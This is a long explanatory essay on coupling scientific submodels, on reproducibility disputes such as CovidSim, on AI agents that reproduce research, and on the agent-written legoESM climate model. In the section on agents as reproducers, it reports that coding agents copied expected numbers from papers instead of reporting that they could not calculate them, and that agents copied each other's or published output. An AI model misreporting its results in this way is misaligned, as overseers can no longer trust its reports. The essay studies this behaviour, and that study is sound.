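The first two rows of the table are based on the description of the French IPSL climate model in *A Schwarz iterative method to evaluate ocean–atmosphere coupling schemes* (Marti, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). The other two describe an invented example, an epidemic model joined to an economic one.

| From | To | Quantity | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | Atmosphere | surface temperature, ice cover, reflectivity, surface speed | °C, fraction, fraction, metres per second |
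| Atmosphere | Ocean | heat, water, drag of the wind | watts, kilograms per second and newtons, all per square metre |
| Epidemic | Economy | people too ill to work | people |
| Economy | Epidemic | contacts at work and in shops | contacts per person per day |

Submodels rarely use the same time step. In the climate model of *FESOM2.8 in single precision* (2026), the atmosphere advances in steps of one hour, but exchanges data with the ocean every two hours and with the vegetation once a day. If an economic model advances by the quarter and an epidemic model by the day, someone has to decide whether the economic model should use the number of people ill on the last day of the quarter or the average over the whole quarter. During an outbreak, these can differ greatly.

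The submodels also rarely share a grid. One atmosphere cell on a coast may lie partly over land and partly over several ocean cells, so the software has to divide its heat among them. A conservative method keeps the total (flux times area) the same on both sides, which simple interpolation between cell centres does not guarantee. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026) lists non-conservative regridding among the causes of instability in coupled models, along with updating the parts at different times.

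### Heat lost between two correct programs

Suppose warm air lies over a cold sea. Warming the air above one square metre by 1°C takes 10 megajoules (MJ), and warming the top layer of the sea below it by the same amount takes 40 MJ. Each day, 2 MJ flow from air to sea for every degree of difference between them. The atmosphere program subtracts each day's flow the same day, but the ocean program adds it a day later, so it adds nothing on the first day.

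| End of day | Heat leaving the air (MJ) | Heat entering the sea (MJ) | Air (°C) | Sea (°C) | Total heat above 0°C (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 20.0 | 10.0 | 600 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 580 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 584 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 16 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 588.2 |

Each program would pass its own conservation check, because its stored heat changes by exactly the flow it used. But after one day, 20 MJ are missing from the total. The missing heat always equals the last flow out of the air, which the ocean program has not added yet. If the coupling software records this heat as in transit, the total stays at 600 MJ.

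The loss becomes permanent if someone stops the run and restarts it without saving the heat in transit. At a steady flow of 1 MJ per square metre a day, or about 12 watts per square metre, losing one day's flow at every monthly restart removes 0.38 watts per square metre on average, which is close to the lower estimate of the planet's energy imbalance. A model can lose money in the same way if firms pay wages in March and the household program adds them in April.

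Exchanging averages or totals over each period, instead of instantaneous values, solves this problem but doesn't remove the delay. According to Marti and colleagues, all coupled models for long climate runs do this because it lets them conserve energy and water to machine precision.

### Errors of timing and order

In many climate models, the ocean and atmosphere run at the same time, and each uses the other's averages from the previous period. To measure the error this causes, Marti and colleagues repeated every period up to 50 times, giving each submodel the other's latest values each time, until the results almost stopped changing. They used the settled result as the reference.

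With an exchange every hour, the change in sea surface temperature over that hour was off by more than 10% in about half of the cases, and by more than 50% in a quarter. Just after sunrise and just before sunset, when sunlight changes fastest, it was off by more than 100% in 45% of cases. Running the atmosphere first, so that the ocean could use the current hour's fluxes, brought the error below 1% in 97% of cases. But the ocean program then has to wait, which slows the whole model. Running each hour twice was about as effective but doubled the amount of computation.

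These errors are in small hourly changes, over five simulated days and away from sea ice, so they don't show how wrong the long-term climate is. Two papers give some evidence of larger effects. In *Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling*, Gross, Wan and colleagues (2016) describe simulations of a tropical cyclone in which repeating each period made the storm's track and strength vary less from run to run. *Stability Analysis of Interface Conditions for Ocean-Atmosphere Coupling* (2019) reports that the standard method can be unstable where air meets sea, land or ice. Over more than a year, the method can get the size and even the direction of the heat flux between ocean and atmosphere wrong.

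The same kind of error occurs inside a single submodel. An atmosphere program typically calculates rain formation, evaporation and the movement of air separately, as if the others did not change during the time step. Gross and colleagues call this splitting, and warn of large errors when processes that compete for the same resource are calculated separately for too long.

Suppose a cloud holds 10 grams of water. In one step, rain formation alone would remove 70% of it, and evaporation alone would remove 60%.

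| How the program combines them | Rain (g) | Evaporation (g) | Left in the cloud (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the starting amount | 7.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| Rain first | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Evaporation first | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Both act continuously (exact) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Either order leaves the right amount of water in the cloud, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. But the ground receives 7.0 or 2.8 grams of rain instead of 5.0, depending on the order.

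Shorter steps reduce this error but take more computer time. The atmosphere model in E3SM uses steps of 300 seconds for cloud physics, although steps of more than a minute are often too long for important rain processes, according to *Leveraging higher-order time integration methods for improved computational efficiency* (2026). Modellers can adjust other parameters to compensate, but they may have to do so again whenever the step changes.

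*Global climate modeling of the Martian water cycle* (2026) calls the time step a tuning parameter. The Mars model in that study normally uses 15-minute steps, and part of its agreement with observations comes from errors that cancel. A coding agent that shortened the steps to make such a model more accurate could therefore worsen its fit to observations without making any mistake.

### Learned components that pass alone and fail inside a model

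Running inside a model is a harder test of a learned component, usually a neural network, than running alone. In an offline test, a researcher gives the component stored inputs and compares its outputs with known correct ones. Inside the model, its outputs change the simulated weather, which then supplies its next inputs. A small error can push the model into conditions outside the training data, where the next error may be larger.

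Early neural networks often failed this way. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments, published between 2020 and 2022, on simulated planets covered by water. Neural networks often became unstable in these experiments, while random forests, another kind of learned model, stayed stable because their predictions were bounded.

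Results have improved since then. In 2024 about 700 teams entered a competition to imitate small-scale weather processes, and the $50,000 in prizes was awarded on offline scores alone. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then tested designs based on the winning entries inside a climate model with a very coarse grid. The study trained six designs in five set-ups, using three random starting points for each combination, which gave 90 networks. Most ran stably for the four or five years of the test.

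The offline scores did not predict which networks would fail. Giving the networks extra inputs, such as conditions at earlier steps, improved the offline scores of every design. But inside the model, the design with the best offline scores crashed within ten simulated days. Another design, which had drifted badly without the extra inputs, had the lowest temperature errors with them. In some set-ups, three networks differed only in their random starting point, yet one crashed and the other two kept running.

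Sarauer and colleagues trained a network to replace the whole cloud scheme of the climate model ICON. The table gives some of their results. R² measures how much of the variation in the right answers the network reproduces, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Training samples | Adjustable numbers in the network | Offline R² | Time before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
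| 20 million | 7,000 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.71 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.74 | at least 10 years |

Networks with higher scores mostly ran longer, but nobody could have predicted from scores of 0.67 and 0.74 that one would run for five days and the other for at least ten years.

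The network also needed limits on its outputs. Without a rule against negative amounts of water, the model crashed within days. Forcing the network to conserve water in every grid cell kept the model stable but put clouds in the wrong places. The original scheme conserves water over a whole column of air, because rain falls out of one cell and into the next. A request for an agent to "enforce conservation" therefore needs to specify the region over which it applies.

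A stable model can still perform poorly. The new scheme was trained on data from 12 days in January. After tuning, it matched observations as well as the ordinary scheme in January, but its mismatch in July was more than twice as large. Over ten years it performed about as well as the ordinary scheme and did not reduce the model's long-term errors.

*ACE2-NEMO* (Antonio, Strommen and colleagues, 2026) joined two submodels that each had a good record. ACE2 is a learned atmosphere that can run stably for thousands of simulated years, and NEMO is an established physical ocean model. In the first coupled runs, sea level fell steadily and sea ice grew. ACE2 balances its own water, but river flow into the ocean came from a fixed table that did not respond to ACE2's rainfall. Without a correction for this mismatch, sea level fell by about a metre a year.

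Over much of the sea ice, heat also flowed from cold to warm, so the team replaced ACE2's heat fluxes there with standard formulas. Near some coasts, large heat fluxes, probably a result of regridding, made the ice so thick that the model crashed. The team removed the heat flux there, which affected about 3% of the ice area.

The repaired model ran for at least a century with a realistic average climate. But El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, was far too weak. When the team supplied the historical rise in carbon dioxide, the model's warming levelled off after 1980, while the real surface warmed by about 0.75°C over the next 30 years. ACE2 itself is partly at fault, because its winds also responded too weakly when the team gave it ocean temperatures from another model. A different pair of learned submodels, whose developers trained them further together, produced a realistic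 El Niño.

### Right units, wrong climate

Economists use integrated assessment models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. These models join a small climate module to an economic one, and three of them, called DICE, FUND and PAGE, have strongly influenced policy. The main quantity passed between the modules is the average global temperature, so the units are easy to get right.

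Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, added 100 billion tonnes of carbon at once to the climate modules of economic models and to 256 models from climate science. In the climate-science models, warming peaked after about ten years and then stayed almost level. Warming took 55 years to peak in the 2013 version of DICE, 68 in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in the 2016 version of DICE. Most of the economic models also left out the fact that oceans and plants absorb carbon less effectively as they take up more of it.

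*On the physics of three integrated assessment models* (Calel and Stainforth, 2017) had already identified one likely cause of the delay. The models assumed that warming the Earth's surface by 1°C takes 1.4 to 1.7 billion joules per square metre, compared with a central estimate of about 0.8 billion from climate research, and a higher figure makes the planet warm more slowly.

The delay matters because economists discount future damage. At 3% a year, $100 of damage counts as $74 if it comes in ten years and $20 if it comes in 55. Dietz and colleagues found that the slow climate modules made the recommended carbon price too low. Checking the connection between the modules would not have revealed this, because the temperature was in the right units even though it rose too slowly.

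### Joining models by rule

Some mathematicians want to make the way submodels are joined checkable. John Baez, Sophie Libkind, Nathaniel Osgood and colleagues have developed rules for building large models out of small diagrams. One kind of diagram, the Petri net, shows groups and the events that move members between them. Another, the stock-flow diagram, shows amounts, the flows between them, and what influences each flow. A diagram is "open" if the modeller has marked some of its groups as places where another diagram may attach.

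A modeller can build the SEIR model, for example, by joining two open diagrams at I. In the first, people move from S to E to I, and in the second, they move from I to R. The first diagram contributes +σE to the daily change in I and the second contributes −γI, so the joined equation is dI/dt = σE − γI. The mathematics guarantees that joining the diagrams and then writing the equations gives the same result as writing the equations for each diagram and then adding them at the shared group. A program can join the diagrams, so no agent has to rewrite the equations and risk dropping a term.

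If one solver then handles all the equations together, there is no delay between the parts. This is practical for an epidemic model but not for models of the global atmosphere and ocean, which have to run as separate programs.

Separate programs can still have typed interfaces. Each input and output has a declared type, which can include its unit, grid, time period and positive direction, and the software rejects connections between mismatched types. This would catch a carbon flux that one program counts as positive into the land and another as positive into the air, but not a wrong number with the right type.

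An assume-guarantee contract adds limits on the values by stating which inputs each submodel assumes and which outputs it guarantees if it gets them. The contract for a learned atmosphere model, for example, could require sea temperatures within the model's training range. NEMO gave ACE2 conditions unlike those in ACE2's training data. A contract could have raised a warning, although it could not have predicted the weak El Niño.

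When two submodels feed each other, arguing from their contracts becomes circular, because each is safe only if the other is. The usual solution is to show that both start within their limits and that, if both have stayed within them so far, each will do so for one more step. It follows that neither ever leaves them.

Such an argument needs numbers, as a change to the earlier example shows. Suppose the sea is replaced with a thin layer of soil that takes only 4 MJ to warm by 1°C. The two programs now use the same flow, but they exchange data so rarely that the air always reaches the soil's old temperature before the next exchange.

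1. The air starts at 20°C and the soil at 10°C. The air cools to 10°C and gives up 100 MJ, which warms the soil to 35°C.

2. The air warms to 35°C by taking 250 MJ from the soil, which cools to −27.5°C.

The gap grows by a factor of 2.5 in every period, while the total heat stays at exactly 240 MJ. Neither program has a bug. A contract can expose the problem, because a 1°C change in the soil changes the heat flow by 10 MJ, which in turn changes the soil's temperature by 2.5°C, so disturbances grow. The sea takes 40 MJ per degree, so the same 10 MJ changes its temperature by only 0.25°C, and disturbances die out.

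| Property of every part | Does the whole have it? |
|---|---|
| Matching units and types | Yes, if software checks every connection |
| Conserved totals | Yes, if everything that leaves one part enters another or counts as in transit |
| No negative amounts | Not always: two processes can each use most of the same water |
| Stability | Not always: the air and soil swing further apart |
| Accuracy | Not always: delays and ordering add errors of their own |
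| Realism | Not always: ACE2 and NEMO together had a weak El Niño |

Proving that the whole model is stable or accurate also requires an argument about how strongly its parts affect each other. For a neural network inside a climate model, nobody has a simple figure like the 2.5°C above.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious proposed use of such models is to control AI itself. *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) would give a powerful AI system a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could guarantee an upper limit on the probability of harm.

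Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements good enough to extend it to things like human biology. Oreskes and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can verify a model of an open system. Building the world model from checked parts doesn't answer this objection, because realistic parts don't guarantee a realistic whole. Someone could validly prove that a policy keeps warming below 2°C in the 2016 version of DICE, but the proof would apply to the model's planet, which takes 180 years to reach its peak temperature, rather than to Earth. Another objection is that people disagree about what counts as harm, so even a perfect world model wouldn't settle the specification.

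Defenders can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it represents its uncertainty accurately. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on this approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, its programme director Nora Ammann calls for models that can represent both known probabilities and deeper ignorance, monitors that compare the model with new observations, and backup controllers that can take over. The reply is convincing for a narrow system such as the electronics of a power supply, but for an epidemic or an economy, uncertainty ranges wide enough to be safe might include almost any outcome.

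ARIA has changed its plans a good deal. Its £59 million programme originally aimed to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI systems were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. In his plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The money now goes to general tools for modelling and proof, and to applications.

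ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme starts with cybersecurity. As of December 2026, its page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then tries to break that software. Software is a sensible place to start because a program is much closer to its mathematical description than an epidemic is to its own.

Ammann lists climate, epidemic and economic models as a later frontier, and says they may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Checking consistency would cover mismatched units, totals that should be conserved but aren't, and broken contracts between submodels. If it also covered agreement between models, it would have caught the slow warming in DICE, which Dietz and colleagues found by comparing DICE with 256 other models. It would miss any mistake that all of those models shared.

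## What does it show when a result can be reproduced?

Dietz and colleagues exposed the slow warming in DICE by comparing it with other people's models on the same question. This is one of four things people mean by reproducing a result. The table applies each of them to the epidemic program with the swapped rates, in which 58% of the town catches the disease instead of 89%.

| | What the second team does | Share infected | What it can reveal |
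|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | runs the same code with the same inputs on the same kind of machine | 58% | missing files or steps, miscopied or invented results, uncontrolled randomness |
| Rerun on another machine | moves the code and inputs to a different computer | 58% | hidden dependence on a compiler, a library or the number of processors |
| Rebuild | writes new code from the same description | 89% | coding mistakes, gaps in the description |
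| New analysis | chooses its own model or data for the same question | depends on its choices | wrong assumptions, choices that decide the answer |

A rerun repeats a fault exactly. The program will give 58% on every computer, just as the economists Reinhart and Rogoff's faulty spreadsheet gives the same wrong average whenever anyone opens it. A second programmer who rebuilds the model from its description will expose the swapped rates, unless they make the same mistake. Rebuilding can't expose the wrong infectious period, because that mistake is in the description. To find it, someone would have to estimate the period again.

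Researchers define "reproducibility" differently. *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation* (Huang and Cetinkaya, 2026) uses it for identical results from the same code and data, and uses "replicability" for consistent results from different code or data. Other researchers also use "reproduction" for rebuilding a model. Huang and Cetinkaya also describe three standards for judging whether two sets of results match. Numerical equivalence requires identical numbers. Distributional equivalence requires that statistical tests detect no difference between many runs of one program and many runs of the other. Relational equivalence requires only the same pattern, such as fewer infections when transmission falls.

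### The dispute over CovidSim

In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated that COVID-19 could kill up to half a million people in the UK if the government did nothing. The estimate came from a simulation of individual people who meet at home, at school and at work. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited it as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that followed. Imperial did not publish the code at first, but later released CovidSim, a version it had reworked with help from Microsoft and others.

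In *Code Review of Ferguson's Model*, an anonymous software engineer (Denim, 2020) complained that the program could give different results from the same seed, the starting number from which a program derives all its random numbers. Researchers in Edinburgh had found that loading a saved copy of the simulated country, instead of building it again, changed the predicted deaths after 80 days by about 80,000.

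Imperial's developers replied that small differences had "historically been considered acceptable" in a random model, and that they disappeared on a single processor. The Edinburgh group still saw them on a single processor, and the developers then found the bug. The program had once reset its random numbers at this point so that both kinds of run would match, but a later edit had broken the reset without anyone noticing. Denim wanted every paper based on the code retracted.

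Denim demanded that runs produce identical numbers (numerical equivalence), while Imperial thought it was enough for many runs to produce the same statistics (distributional equivalence). If the program requests one extra random number, every later request gets a different number, so different simulated people catch the virus on different days. Holsti pointed out in an online discussion among programmers that this changes a single run but not the statistics of many runs.

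That explanation may account for even a gap of 80,000 deaths. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that total deaths varied by only about 5% between random runs, but the timing of the peak varied by about five days. In an epidemic like the one in the four-equation model, about 3% of all deaths occur on each day around the peak. If half a million people die, shifting the peak by five days can change the running total by about 80,000.

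Denim's criticism of the testing was stronger. If the same seed always gives the same run, a programmer can tidy the code and confirm that the results haven't changed. Otherwise, a bug that raises predicted deaths by 3% is hard to distinguish from chance, and averaging many runs won't remove the error. This was a reason to test the program better, but it did not show that the averages in Report 9 were wrong.

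### What the independent check covered

Stephen Eglen of Cambridge co-founded CODECHECK, a service in which an outsider runs the code behind a paper. CODECHECK (2020) issued a certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, Eglen's output was identical to files that Ferguson produced with the new code. It did not exactly match Report 9, but most differences were under 5%. They arose because the new code's results no longer varied for a given seed, it used slightly different population data, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 used one.

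Imperial also reported identical output on Linux, Mac and Windows for a fixed seed and number of parallel threads. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) matched Report 9 exactly with the original code, but only in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed.

Eglen did not review the epidemiology. In his certificate for another Imperial analysis, *CODECHECK Certificate 2020-011* (2020), he warns that such a check does not establish whether the original analysis is correct. So Nature's headline, *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020), could be accurate even though software engineers were calling the same code "a buggy mess".

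Rice and colleagues noticed that Report 9 described closing universities as well as schools, but the input file for one of its scenarios left the universities open. Rerunning that file can't reveal the fault, because it gives the same death counts that Imperial got. A programmer rebuilding the model from the text would have closed the universities.

The inputs were a larger problem. Report 9's scenarios for slowing the epidemic used an R0 of 2.2 or 2.4, but Rice and colleagues found that values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted the recorded deaths best. Changing other inputs might also have improved the fit.

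Edeling and colleagues measured how much such uncertainty matters. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from Imperial, the team explored 60 and then varied the 19 most influential together, in 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. To compare the uncertainty going in with the uncertainty coming out, they used the ratio

(average of σ/μ for the output) / (average of σ/μ for the inputs)

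where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean. The ratio was about 3 in one scenario and 2 in the other. At a ratio of 3, inputs that are uncertain by 10% give a death toll that is uncertain by 30%.

For the scenario with the higher ratio, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times the predicted number. The 5% differences that Eglen found were tiny in comparison. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation between runs: the latent period, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. Even with this much variation, the runs did not cover the recorded deaths well.

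### Most COVID-era models failed earlier

Few models were reproduced as successfully as CovidSim. In *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) tried to rerun 100 randomly chosen studies from January 2020 to August 2022, along with the 100 most cited. They set up clean Windows and Linux machines for each study, corrected small errors such as wrong file paths, and set no time limit.

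| | Random 100 | Most cited 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Provided a link to code | 19 | 48 |
| All results in the main article reproduced | 4 | 11 |
| At least one result reproduced, but not all | 8 | 22 |

Missing code was the main obstacle. Even in journals that required a statement about code, only 18 of 34 articles gave a working link. When authors did share code, Henderson and colleagues could reproduce everything in only a little over a fifth of cases. When they couldn't, it was usually because something was missing. Programs very rarely ran to the end and gave different numbers. The audit shows that outsiders couldn't check most of these models, but not how many were wrong.

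### When people write the program again

Researchers rebuild models even less often. Huang and Cetinkaya cite a search of six journals in which only nine of 348 articles on agent-based models (which, like CovidSim, simulate individuals) tried to replicate an existing model. They also cite two studies in which versions of the same model gave significantly different results on different software platforms.

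In a classic comparison, *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same data and settings to nine commercial packages used in the search for oil and gas. The packages turn recorded vibrations into pictures of underground rock. Different companies had written them in the same programming language, using the same or similar published algorithms. The disagreement between packages grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. It was not random, so averaging the nine results would not have reliably removed it.

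Each of those packages could have reproduced its own results when rerun. When two programs meant to do the same calculation disagree by more than their numerical error, either at least one is wrong or the description of the calculation allows both versions. For their comparison, Hatton and Roberts needed packages that companies had spent years developing, but AI agents can now write a second version of a program in hours.

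### Agents as reproducers

Agents can already do much of the repair work that an audit like Henderson's requires. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) made 130 broken versions of five analyses that ran correctly, with faults ranging from a wrong file path to missing blocks of code. Agents that could run the code restored the original results in 69–96% of cases, depending on the agent and the difficulty. Language models that received only the script and error messages, or those plus the paper and other files, restored them in 31–79%.

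In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on ordinary reruns of 221 results from 54 papers. They kept only results that had come out identically in three runs by hand, except for ten that nobody could reproduce from the files provided. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the results right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. For whole papers, the figures were 78.0% and 35.8%.

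Both agents recognised all ten impossible results when they had only the code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's score fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the text instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. An agent therefore shouldn't see a result before checking it.

In a rebuild, the agent doesn't get the code either. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already verified as reproducible:

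1. A language model extracts the methods from the paper, and software blanks out the numbers in its tables.

2. An agent receives the methods, the empty tables and the original data, and writes Python code to fill the tables in. It may not open the paper or the original code.

3. A program compares each new number with the published one.

4. Another agent traces the discrepancies to their causes.

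Most of the important numbers were coefficients, which measure how strongly one thing goes with another. Depending on the agent, 75–91% of the rebuilt coefficients had the right sign. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, got over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, roughly the range that statistical uncertainty alone would allow. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, which made up 14% of the total for the best agent. No agent got more than about a fifth of the papers almost entirely right.

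The results also varied from one attempt to the next. When two of the agents repeated their attempts at 20 papers, estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25–32% of comparisons between attempts. A single failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of the discrepancies to papers that described their own code incompletely or wrongly. One paper did not state which number in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent assumed 100 and another correctly assumed 200. The agent that sorted the causes was not very reliable, since human reviewers confirmed only 33 of 49 labels. Still, a rebuild tests the description as well as the code, which is valuable when the description is the specification of an AI-built model.

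These papers analyse existing data with standard statistical methods. This is probably easier than rebuilding a simulation, as the agents' failures on the physics papers in PRBench suggest.

### The same question, analysed 150 times

Agents that make no mistakes can still reach different answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one large American investment fund and asked each of them the same six questions about how its market had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while a similar study with 164 human teams had taken an estimated 27 person-years.

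One question was whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the answers.

The agents' answers varied almost as much after they saw reviews from other AI systems. After they saw the five top-rated reports, answers converged within the groups that used the same measure, but mostly through imitation. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A modeller who lets agents discuss their results until they agree may learn very little from the agreement.

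Gao and Xiao then used the disagreement as the basis for a method called agentic multiverse analysis. One agent lists the choices an analyst could defend, such as which years to include. A second agent rejects invalid options before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. They ran 1,755 versions of the analyses in ten published papers, at a typical cost of $56 per paper.

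The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers. But in two papers, no version of the analysis kept both the published direction of the effect and its statistical significance. The most robust result, one of two in its paper, kept both in 78% of versions. The direction alone usually held. These percentages depend on which options the agents listed and accepted, so they are not probabilities that a finding is true. In three papers, the validating agent rejected a choice behind the authors' main result, and the authors might well dispute that.

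The same method would also work for AI-built simulations. For example, running the Italian epidemic model with every defensible combination of vaccination rates and start dates would show whether rapid vaccination gives the best outcome in most of them or only in the one the agent chose.

### Is agreement between AI rebuilds independent evidence?

Several rebuilds can match even when all of them are wrong, for example because the agents misread the specification in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 specifications go to several agents, and that every agent misreads 50 of them in the same way. Each agent also makes a mistake of its own in 30% of cases, never the same one as another agent. A single program is then wrong 33.5% of the time. Two programs agree in 490 cases, and both are wrong in about 25 of those, or 5%. Ten programs all agree in only 28 cases, and they are still wrong in 5% of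 those. Comparing programs therefore exposes individual mistakes but not the shared one, however many agents are added. The doubled demand in the factory study was a shared mistake of this kind.

Agents also tend to make the same choices as one another. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted a trend line. None used relative changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams did. The wording of the task may have encouraged this. Using models from different companies adds some variety. Of 35 Codex agents given the same task, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

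Another danger is that agents copy results instead of reproducing them independently. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that were not isolated found and copied each other's output. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them. Isolating the agents and withholding the published results prevents most of this, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. CovidSim's code has been public since 2020, so an agent that rebuilds CovidSim from Report 9 may be partly reproducing code from its training data.

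The evidence so far suggests that memorization is not the main reason for the agents' success. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before two models' training cutoffs with five published after, and found no significant difference, though ten papers are too few to rule out a modest effect. Alizadeh and colleagues also found no significant difference. In a separate test, they removed the names from the files and asked the agents to identify each paper. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1% of papers, and Codex for none. But a model could have memorized a piece of code without being able to identify who wrote it.

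Differences between a paper and its code offer a sharper test of whether an agent is remembering the original. If an agent given only the text of Report 9 wrote a program that left the universities open in that one scenario, as the original code does, it would probably be remembering that code. A correct guess about an undocumented detail, such as the number for Democrats, is weaker evidence of memory, because the agent may have worked it out from the data.

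If an AI's rebuild disagrees with the original model, the AI's memory is a less likely explanation than if they agree, because memory should pull the rebuild towards the published answer. For example, the AI-built versions of the wind-turbine workshop exposed the wrong crane rule by differing from the published model. If a rebuild matches the original, a modeller can run both programs on new inputs that have no published results. Remembering published numbers wouldn't help the rebuild match there, but a rebuild based on remembered code would still reproduce the original's faults.

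## How was an Earth system model written by AI agents checked?

Sometimes modellers want a faithful copy of an existing program, because a new program is easier to trust once it matches an old one that many people have used. legoESM, the October 2026 model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, relies heavily on such comparisons. Its builders used established programs as reference implementations, which means they treated the old program's output as the correct answer when testing the new one.

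In nine months, the project produced about 620,000 lines of model code, 824,000 lines of tests and 555,000 lines of scripts for running and analysing simulations. Coding agents wrote most of this code, which averaged roughly 7,400 lines a day, far too many for the 15 authors to check by reading.

The scientists kept control through a specification they called the project's "constitution". It fixed the conserved quantities, the sign and unit conventions, the permitted schemes, the literature to follow, and the criteria each component had to meet. They wrote it in an agentic coding environment, so AI may have helped write it too. Anthropic's Claude then wrote most of the code. For the hardest problems, the team had an agent repeat the same task, with the latest test results each time, until it reached a set target.

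### From single terms to a whole ocean

OpenAI's Codex, an AI from a separately trained family, reviewed every substantial change. Gentine and colleagues report that it often found subtle errors or poor judgements, but they give no count, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. The agents also wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code, for most of the model. An agent's tests can repeat its own misreadings, so the checks against targets from outside the project matter more.

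Some of those targets come from theory. If every other force is switched off, moving water on a rotating planet travels in circles, and at 45° latitude each circle takes about 17 hours. A program with the wrong rotation term would get the time or the direction wrong. Friction within the fluid should make a ripple die out four times as fast if its wavelength is halved. legoESM reproduced both behaviours, and its errors in transport and gravity waves shrank at the expected rate on finer grids.

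The model's atmosphere component then had to pass standard test cases that modellers have shared for decades. In one, the wind carries a bell-shaped patch of some substance around the globe, and the patch should keep its shape. Others simulate a growing storm system and flow over a single mountain. The team ran the simpler cases on four grids and got nearly identical results. The only visible difference was small ripples around the patch on one grid, which theory predicts for the method used on that grid.

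The main reference implementation for the ocean was NEMO. The team ran legoESM and NEMO in the same simplified basin for 360 simulated days. Their results typically differed by 0.005°C in surface temperature and 0.1 mm in sea level. This is strong evidence that legoESM can compute what NEMO computes, but the test would not catch a mistake in NEMO that legoESM reproduced.

The team did not require legoESM's output to match the old code's digit for digit. legoESM can calculate how any output responds to any input, which helps with tuning, but that ability sometimes requires replacing an abrupt switch in the old code with a smooth curve. Someone therefore has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a September meeting where Sameer Mohammed, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, warned that when new code does not exactly match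 the old, the differences can enter as silent failures.

Lahlou (2026), a member of the legoESM team, explains in slides how such a comparison works for a related land model. The translators record inputs and outputs from the running Fortran program, then run the same tests on both the Fortran and Python versions. They also use property-based tests, in which software generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for each.

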